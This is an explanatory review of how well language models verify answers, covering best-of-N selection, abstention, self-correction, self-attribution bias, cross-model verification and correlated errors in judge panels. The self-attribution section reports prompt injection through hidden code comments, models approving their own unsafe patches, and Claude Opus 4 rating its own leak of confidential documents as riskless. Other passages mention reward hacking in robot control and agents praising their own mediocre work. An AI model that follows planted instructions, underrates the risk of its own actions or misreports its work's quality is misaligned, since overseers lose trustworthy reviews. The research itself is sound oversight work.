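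Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose correct answers have a higher mean score ($\mu_c > \mu_w$), but the scores of wrong answers vary more ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$). Accuracy then rises at first and later falls, and the wrong answers catch up at roughly

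$$n^\star = e^{d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 7 candidates. If the second standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it happens at about 3,000. A modest error in estimating the spread can therefore greatly change the safe number of candidates.

Such failures seem to be uncommon at ordinary values of $N$. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models (models trained to score answers) on five tasks, with 32 candidates per question. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all on a coding task. In one of the six, accuracy peaked with two candidates and was 6 points lower with 32. These results do not rule out failures at larger $N$. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, for models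 that control robots, actions with over-optimistic scores were increasingly selected as $N$ grew. Choosing among candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, helped modestly.

### When to abstain or ask a person

A false rejection does little harm if the system can easily try again, but if it has only one attempt, a correct answer is lost. Iyengar measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. An agent that always submitted its only patch resolved 32.5% of the issues. When it submitted only patches that a model verifier scored at 0.5 or higher, it resolved 25.1%. The best policy in these tests was to use no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

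That comparison counts a withheld patch as just as bad as a wrong one, which is often unrealistic. Let a correct answer be worth $b$, a wrong one cost $c$ and no answer count as zero. If $q$ is the precision, submitting an accepted answer is better than abstaining when

$$qb > (1-q)c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system should submit an answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be correct. In the worked example, it should submit accepted answers to the easier problems, which are correct 82% of the time, and abstain on the harder ones, where accepted answers are correct only 19% of the time.

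A third option is to ask a person to review the answer. Suppose a review costs $h$ and the reviewer always judges correctly. Review is better than submitting unchecked if $h < (1-q)c$, and better than abstaining if $h < qb$. With the same costs, review is worthwhile on the harder problems if it costs less than 19% of the value of a correct answer. On the easier ones, it is worthwhile up to 73%, even though those answers are good enough to submit without review.

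A verifier with low precision can still save reviewers a lot of work. On the harder problems, a person who reads only the 235 accepted answers finds 45 of the 50 correct ones, and reads about five answers for each correct one instead of twenty. Feng and colleagues worked this way on the Erdős problems. Mathematicians who were mostly not specialists in the relevant areas cut the 212 answers to 27 candidates, which experts then examined closely.

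*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) uses two score thresholds to decide automatically when to escalate an answer. The system accepts answers that score above the higher threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends those in between to a trusted but costly checker. It also sends the checker a random sample of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject, and uses the results to adjust the thresholds. The paper proves limits on wrong acceptances and wrong rejections that hold with high probability.

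## Can a model judge its own output?

The easiest way to check an answer is to ask the model that produced it to look again. In 2023 this seemed to work. Methods called Self-Refine, Reflexion and RCI had a model answer a question, criticise its answer and then answer again. RCI's reported gains were about 7% on school mathematics and 15% on common-sense questions.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed that the gains from self-correction in the RCI and Reflexion experiments came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop. The loop ended if the first answer was right, so the model could not change it to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this help on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions.

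| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Review, stopping once correct | One review, no help | Two reviews, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and a review corrects a fraction $u$ of its wrong answers but spoils a fraction $v$ of its right ones. Accuracy rises only if

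$$(1-p)\,u > p\,v$$

At GPT-4's starting accuracy on GSM8K, $u$ has to be more than 21 times $v$. Neither model came close. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to correct a wrong one. The collapse on CommonSenseQA probably also has another cause. The wrong options there look relevant to the question, and asking the model to review its answer may push it towards another option.

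Self-Refine improved results on a constrained writing task because its review prompt stated the requirements more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

### What reasoning models changed

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer and often check it unprompted. Silver, Sun and colleagues tested how well such checks catch errors in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025). They took the first 100 tokens of a model's solution, had another model plant an error such as a misplaced decimal point, and let the first model continue as if it had written the error itself. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 still solved 89.3% of GSM8K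 problems, compared with 96.4% without the errors. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the much smaller Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%.

Planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied errors that models made themselves. They located the first candidate answer and every later one in the working of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. More than 90% of the re-examinations left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first candidates, but the working after the first candidate used 17% to 48% of all the tokens.

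These figures somewhat understate the value of checking, because re-examining a correct answer cannot improve it, and the count excludes mistakes the model fixed before reaching a first answer. The gain in accuracy is small, but the models of 2023 lost accuracy. Oddly, the models re-examined their answers more on the easier benchmarks than on the harder ones.

### Self-attribution bias

Self-review also decides whether an agent's work goes ahead. Coding agents review their own changes before a merge, and some systems ask a model whether its next action is safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges an action differently when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They give the number of models as ten, although they name eleven, all from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model rated actions in three formats:

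- *baseline*: the action appears in the user's message in a fresh context;
- *previous turn*: the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating;
- *same turn*: the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

In one experiment, Khullar and colleagues had models rate the correctness of patches for real software issues. The issues were chosen because a weaker model had failed to solve them, and the projects' own tests determined which patches were correct. To measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones, they used the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and random ratings give 0.5.

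The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given a correct and an incorrect patch, the model ranked them in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 in a fresh context, but 8 or 11 times in 100 when reviewing its own work in the same conversation. The drop came mainly from incorrect patches, whose ratings rose more than those of correct ones. This raises the false positive rate of a verifier with a fixed threshold.

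In a second experiment, on security, the researchers hid comments in the code that were written to look like instructions from its maintainers and called for unsafe practices, such as building database queries in a way attackers can exploit. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked the same model whether to approve them. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times as likely. In a simulated office where a model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline format but at 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

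Merely telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. When the patch appeared in the user's message, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The large shifts occurred when the patch appeared in the model's own turn. Varying how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating code for harm did not consistently change the bias.

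The cause is still unknown. Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to the human tendency to defend a decision already made, but they did not look inside the models for a mechanism.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

To measure a verifier's reliability, developers usually collect labelled examples, such as patches written by people or other models. They can test a self-review prompt by inserting each patch into the conversation as if the model had written it. Khullar and colleagues call this *off-policy* evaluation. In *on-policy* evaluation, the model rates work it generated itself.

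When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two self-review formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who saw only this result would expect the model to separate good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, and would set the approval threshold accordingly. In use, the agent would review its own patches, tell good from bad less accurately, and approve more bad patches than the developer expected.

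This comparison also helps rule out the explanation that the self-review prompts simply encouraged leniency. If they had, other models' patches would have received higher ratings too, and mostly they did not. Something about the model's own patches leads it to rate them higher, perhaps because it recognises them in some way.

The bias can persist with fixed examples. Ratings also shifted in a set of 200 computer-use scenarios, half involving phishing or scam emails, even though none of the tested models had produced the actions. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reported a related "blind spot" in which models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors when a user supplied them. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) gives the average rate of such failures as 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training.

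Song's experiment shows how hard it is to use planted errors to measure the benefit of a fresh context. He had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and put five errors in each. He then compared reviews using F1, a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. A fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in the original session 21.7%. The first two scores were not significantly different. Song excluded one of the three single-review runs because he could not verify its records. The planted errors were not the model's own, so by Khullar and colleagues' account this design could hide much of the advantage of a fresh context.

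A developer can easily avoid the bias by copying the action and the relevant transcript into a new context and asking for the rating there. Asking a follow-up question in the same conversation takes less computation, because the software can reuse what it has already computed, but the rating may be worse. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple interactions, so it is still unknown how large the difference is in sessions that run for hours.

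### Self-preference

Self-attribution bias changes a model's rating of the same action, whereas *self-preference* is a tendency to favour its own output or style over alternatives. Khullar and colleagues trace the evidence for self-preference to a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and that this recognition went together with preference. Later that year, Wataoka and colleagues offered another explanation: models give higher scores to text they find predictable, including their own.

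Later work has cast doubt on how much of this is bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model that writes better than its rivals should give itself higher scores, so the paper compares a judge's scores for its own answers with independent "gold" judgments of the same answers. Not every model favours itself. In *UDA* (2025), the gap between a model's rating of its own answers and other judges' ratings ranged from −38% to +90% on one benchmark.

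Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose sets of 20 story ideas from a common list of 200, then rated all the sets on seven-point scales without knowing who had chosen them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. The researchers found no self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar marks. A simple classifier could identify which model had chosen a set half the time, against 10% by chance, so the models' choices were distinguishable. But the experiment cannot show whether judges favour their own prose style, because the models only selected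 ideas.

Labels did change the ratings in a second experiment, where the prompt described a set as the judge's own or as another model's, and half of these descriptions were false. Sets labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and sets labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5, whoever had chosen them. This effect is not much larger than the weak effect of stated authorship in Khullar and colleagues' experiments. The difference is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, while the averages for different stated authors in the code experiment typically stayed within 5% of the range.

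### Models grading their own mathematics

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems. They kept 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in them. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, followed from an earlier mistake or relied on a claim without enough justification.

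Weak verifiers failed by accepting almost everything. The paper's summary scores imply the following rates for verifying steps from all three generators:

| Verifier | Accepts correct steps ($T$) | Accepts wrong steps ($F$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% |

Gemini accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's, and it missed errors most often in its own work. That could be favouritism, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors, so they may have been subtle. All three verifiers caught Claude's errors most easily.

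Pandit and colleagues also compared, for each problem, the share of steps a model got right with the share it graded correctly when checking itself. The second share was higher on all but a few problems, which they take as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But this test is easy to pass, because a verifier that accepts every step grades only the right steps correctly, which makes the two shares equal. For the second share to be higher, a model only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

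More reasoning clearly helped here, unlike with self-attribution bias. gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. The score is the harmonic mean of the shares of right and wrong steps the model identified. A majority vote of up to 16 quick verdicts from a smaller model in the same family was barely better than a single verdict.

### How to read a model's confidence

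A verdict of "correct" says nothing about how close the decision was. If a developer can see the scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens, they can also extract a degree of confidence. The method, which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, shows the model a question with its own answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. Instead of letting the model write a reply, the software reads the scores $\ell_{\text{True}}$ and $\ell_{\text{False}}$ for the two possible words and converts them into a probability:

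$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{True}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{True}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{False}}}}$$

If the score for "True" is 2 higher than the score for "False", the probability of "True" is 88%. Calculating this probability differs from asking a model to write how sure it is, which produces more generated text and depends strongly on the wording of the request.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared P(True) with the probability that the model gave to the wording of its chosen option when answering, which needs no second question. The tests were ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table gives each signal's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

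| Model | ARC: answer probability | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: answer probability | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On the science questions, asking the model whether its answer was true helped for the two Qwen models and Phi-2. When its answers were ranked by P(True), Qwen-7B could answer 46% of the questions with a 10% error rate, compared with 33% when they were ranked by answer probability. Averaging the probability over the length of the answer, a common alternative, gave an AUROC of only 0.555 for this model, so how useful P(True) appears depends heavily on the baseline. On TruthfulQA, P(True) did worse than answer probability for every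 model. TinyLlama's AUROC was 0.363, which means it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

Phalod suggests that a model may notice when its reasoning is shaky but not when a fluent answer is false. This is only a plausible reading, because the two tests differ in other ways and all the models are small. A good AUROC also does not make P(True) an accurate probability. In some settings the ranking improved while P(True) matched actual accuracy less closely. A developer who wants to submit only answers that are at least 80% likely to be correct therefore has to check on labelled answers what accuracy each value corresponds to, rather than just setting the threshold at 0.8.

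### What training can repair

Leniency is the easiest fault to fix. In the Anthropic article on coding agents, Prithvi Rajasekaran, whom InfoQ (2026) identifies as an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs, reports that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. He found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical through its prompt than to make a generator critical of its own work.

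Developers can also train models to verify. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small Qwen2.5 models solve mathematics problems. A program labelled each solution by comparing it with a reference answer. The models then practised judging an equal mix of their own right and wrong solutions, and earned a reward for each correct verdict. The researchers trained other copies only to solve problems.

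Training the smallest model to solve problems barely improved its ability to verify solutions. Its accuracy at judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training to verify raised it to 62.3%. In the largest model, the two kinds of training helped about equally, with gains of 4.4 and 5.0 points, so the difference may not hold at larger scales.

Training the models only to verify answers also taught them to solve problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, the smallest model solved 21.7% of problems after verification training and 20.2% after training to solve problems. The largest solved 38.4% after verification training and 38.9% after training to solve, but the verification-trained version used about a quarter as many tokens. Alternating the two kinds of training raised the largest model's score to 40.3%. The models also got better at recovering from errors planted in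 their working, which suggests that they learned to check when a check was useful.

All of this training depended on reference answers. Chen and colleagues also discarded every question that a model got wrong on all its attempts, since such questions usually exceed its ability and teach it little. Self-verification is most likely to fail on those questions. A model that has learned a false fact can state it and then confirm it from the same weights, and neither a fresh context nor a sceptical prompt supplies the correct fact. Training can correct a particular false belief once someone else has identified it, but it can't give a model a general way to detect errors for which it has no evidence. That evidence has to come from outside the model, such as from a document, a test or a model from another family that doesn't share the mistake.

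Rajasekaran asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a tool for making video games, first alone and then with a planner and an evaluator that ran on the same model. The game made by the single agent looked finished but did not respond to the controls. In the second run, which cost more than 20 times as much, the evaluator tested the running application, found faults that the generator's self-evaluation had not removed, and sent them back to be fixed. The resulting game was playable. The planner contributed too, so the comparison does not isolate the evaluator's effect. With the next model, Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran found that the evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks the generator already did reliably, but still helped with tasks at the edge of its ability.

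## Is a second model, or a panel of models, a better verifier?

A second model can reject a false claim that the generator would confirm, provided it doesn't make the same mistake. How often it catches such errors depends on which two models a developer pairs. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, researchers at New York University compared pairings by having 37 open models from seven families solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge one another's solutions. A *family* is a line of related models in several sizes, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3.

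### Verifying within and across model families

Verifier gain (precision minus the base rate) was smallest when models verified their own solutions, slightly larger when they verified solutions from other models in their family, and largest when they verified solutions from other families. Models that were better at solving problems gained no more from self-verification than weaker models did. The better solvers also accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

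The strongest families tested, Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 models, gained almost nothing from self-verification, while the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 gained a little. The researchers suggest that the newer models already check their work while solving the problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to catch. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of the older families'.

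This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A phrase like "let me check" doesn't show that the model corrected anything, and Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models seldom change an answer when they re-examine it. The comparison also includes only four families, so some other difference between the older and newer models could be responsible.

The averages also don't hold the generator fixed. When a strong model verifies its own work, the generator is strong too, but many of the models it verifies from other families are weaker and leave more errors to remove. This probably explains some of the advantage of cross-family verification, because even a verifier with fixed error rates gains less when the generator is usually right.

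In a second analysis, the researchers directly measured how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were, by converting each solution into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled their own, and the gain was smaller. Within families, verifiers also accepted more wrong answers as similarity rose, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

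Training for reasoning made the Qwen models better than their base versions at verifying other model families' solutions, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers. All of these results come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, working on problems with a definite answer and without tools that could supply new evidence.

### Stronger generators make less visible errors

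The generator's ability matters as well as its family. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both generators and verifiers on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. It defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

Verifiers recognised correct answers more reliably on easier problems, but they did not consistently catch more wrong ones. This seems to be because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. If a verifier's own solution is wrong, it rejects a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake.

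The generator's ability, by contrast, had little effect on the recognition of correct answers but a large effect on the detection of wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems on which every generator had made at least one error, so the gap does not simply reflect the stronger model failing on different problems. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Strong ones might miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, producing a well-organised but wrong solution.

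In terms of the false positive rate, the change is from 32% to 83%. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers from both generators, and that the weaker generator is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 80%. The precision formula then gives:

| Generator | Correct before verification | Correct among accepted answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker ($F = 0.32$) | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
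| Stronger ($F = 0.83$) | 80% | 82% | 2 points |

The stronger generator is still the better choice, but the verifier adds almost nothing to it. A developer who upgrades the generator and keeps the same verifier can therefore expect approvals to add less information than before. Zhou and colleagues found a real case of filtering narrowing the difference between generators. With GPT-4o as the verifier, the gap between Gemma 2's 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter models shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5 on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems.

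A stronger verifier helps in some cases. On problems of medium difficulty, verification accuracy rose almost in proportion to the verifier's own ability to solve the problems. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for always giving the same verdict. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most of the errors. These verifiers are old, and longer reasoning improved verification in some of the tests. But errors from stronger generators were still harder to catch when the researchers repeated the experiment with reasoning models.

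### QED: separate sessions and specific checks

A coherent argument with one early mistake is especially dangerous in research mathematics, where nobody has an answer key. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that tries to produce a complete proof from a problem statement. In the researchers' earliest attempts, one model wrote and verified the proofs in separate sessions. The verifier never saw the prover's reasoning, but it often missed subtle flaws, which they attribute to the model having the same tendencies in both roles. They also found that a verifier told to check everything at once overlooked critical problems.

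The released system gives the verifier only the original problem and the finished proof, and splits its work into six phases:

1. Compare the statement that the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word. Any discrepancy fails the proof.
2. Check that the proof covers every part of the problem and contains an actual argument.
3. Look up each cited theorem, compare its wording with the source, and check that its conditions hold.
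4. Check that the proof's intermediate claims, which the prover must lay out as a tree, together establish the main claim.
5. Apply any further rules that human experts have supplied.
6. Go through the proof step by step, checking the logic and the calculations.

The sixth phase uses the most compute, so it runs only if the proof passes the other five. The order also matters because a step-by-step check can approve a correct proof of the wrong theorem. An and colleagues saw models add an assumption, weaken a conclusion or prove a special case, and present the result as a solution to the original problem. They also tended to write out routine steps at length and dismiss the hard one as "clearly" true. QED therefore requires the prover to mark its most difficult original steps and explain them in full, and the verifier checks that the prover marked the right ones.

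Comparing the wording can't fix a badly chosen problem. In one project, experts asked for a mathematical function that met certain conditions. QED, running on Claude Opus 4.6, found one and proved that it met them, but the experts saw that it was a degenerate case, which their conditions had been too weak to exclude. After they strengthened the conditions, QED found a suitable function.

Experts supplied 18 research projects without known solutions, and QED solved five. In runs where GPT-5.5 was both prover and verifier, the verifier judged 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, all of which experts confirmed. An and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but 17 is the number of accepted proofs, so the result is a precision of 17 out of 17. A false positive rate divides the wrong acceptances by the number of incorrect candidates. Unless somebody also grades the 197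 rejected proofs, that number is unknown, and so is the number of correct proofs the verifier rejected.

Seventeen successes leave considerable room for error. If each accepted proof has an independent probability $e$ of being wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in 17 is $(1-e)^{17}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/17} \approx 0.16$$

The result is therefore compatible with an error share of up to about 16% at 95% confidence. The true uncertainty is larger, because QED solved only five projects and many of the 17 proofs probably concern the same few problems.

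QED's record still looks much better than that of the Google DeepMind verifier, which approved mostly flawed answers to Erdős problems. The two systems used different models on different problems, so the comparison can't show how much QED's design contributed. An and colleagues removed individual checks to test their effect, but on only two problems. Without the citation check, one proof relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished notes. QED can combine models from different companies, but the 17 acceptances come from a single model working in separate sessions. They suggest that a model can approve its own proofs fairly reliably when it runs specific checks in a fresh context, but they don't show whether a second model would do better.

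### How many independent votes a panel provides

Because one verifier can miss an error, a developer might ask several and accept the majority verdict. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the mathematical argument for majority voting in 1785. If every voter is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

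To see what happens when the errors are not independent, let $e_i$ be 1 if judge $i$ is wrong on an item and 0 if it is right. Suppose that each of these variables has variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two have correlation $r$. The share of the $k$ judges that are wrong then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)r\right]$$

For $n$ independent judges the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of *effective votes*:

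$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Nine judges count as nine votes when $r = 0$, but as only one when $r = 1$, because they then always fail together. For any $r$ above zero, a panel can't count as more than $1/r$ votes, however many judges it has.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel had

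$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

effective votes. Five such judges would already have 1.95, and an unlimited number would have less than 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the items. A simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. On the other 29, all nine were wrong, which would be almost impossible if their errors were independent.

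The reference labels account for some of this. Each was the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If 55 people say that one sentence implies another and 45 say it doesn't, nine models that side with the 45 are all counted as wrong. Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, though, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed. It had 1.99 on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed.

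Some items are also harder for every model. The simulation allowed for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed on them, which explained only a small part of the shortfall. But human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard, so shared difficulty could explain more of the shortfall than the simulation suggests. The cause doesn't change how often a unanimous panel is wrong, so it doesn't affect how far to trust one.

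Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. Pairs from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Limiting the panel to one judge per family slightly reduced its number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors.

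The earlier *When Does Verification Pay Off?* did find an advantage for cross-family verification, but it included much weaker generators and measured how well verifiers filtered the generators' solutions. Kohli's judges, by contrast, were all fairly capable and classified the same items. Together, the results suggest that a verifier from a different family can help, but that the developer's name is a poor measure of how different two models are.

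The best single judge did about as well as the panel on the main dataset and beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the other three. But identifying the best judge requires labelled examples. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main dataset, so a developer without such examples would have gained 4.5 points on average by using the panel instead of picking one judge at random.

### Do errors converge as models improve?

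Correlated errors also appear in groups of models much larger than the nine judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face the figures were 42% and 13%.

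Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. But models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also had more similar errors, even after allowing for these factors. One pair from different companies, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two.

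A verifier that answers the question itself accepts a wrong answer exactly when it makes the same mistake. If it fails on half of the questions that the generator got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, its false positive rate is 30%. Kim and colleagues graded models this way, using the answers of a strong model, the judge, as the key. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it sometimes marked their correct answers wrong.

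Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure compares observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

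If two models each get 70% of four-option questions right and are independent, they will both be right 49% of the time and give the same wrong answer 3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.52$. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, $\kappa = 0.24/0.48 = 0.5$. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option rather than only their final choices.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to one another. In a separate test, nine models judged free-text answers without an answer key, and each gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama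 model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B).

Both studies compare models at different levels of ability, and neither shows what causes the similarity. Mistakes in the benchmarks may contribute. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error. Such questions make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as it makes fewer real ones. This could also explain part of the drop in error detection that Zhou and colleagues measured with stronger generators.

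Fewer errors can get through in total even when correlation rises. Suppose a generator and a verifier are each wrong on 40% of questions, with an error correlation of 0.2, and an error gets through whenever both are wrong. Adding the covariance to the product of the error rates, as in Ghanem's formula, gives $0.16 + 0.2 \times 0.24 = 0.208$. If better models are each wrong on only 10% of questions but have a correlation of 0.5, the result is $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$. Undetected errors fall from about 21% of all answers to 5.5%. This improvement comes from the generator making fewer errors, because the verifier misses 52% of them in the first case and 55% in the second, despite being much more accurate in the second.

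In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. They compared two of these, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models released in 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria.

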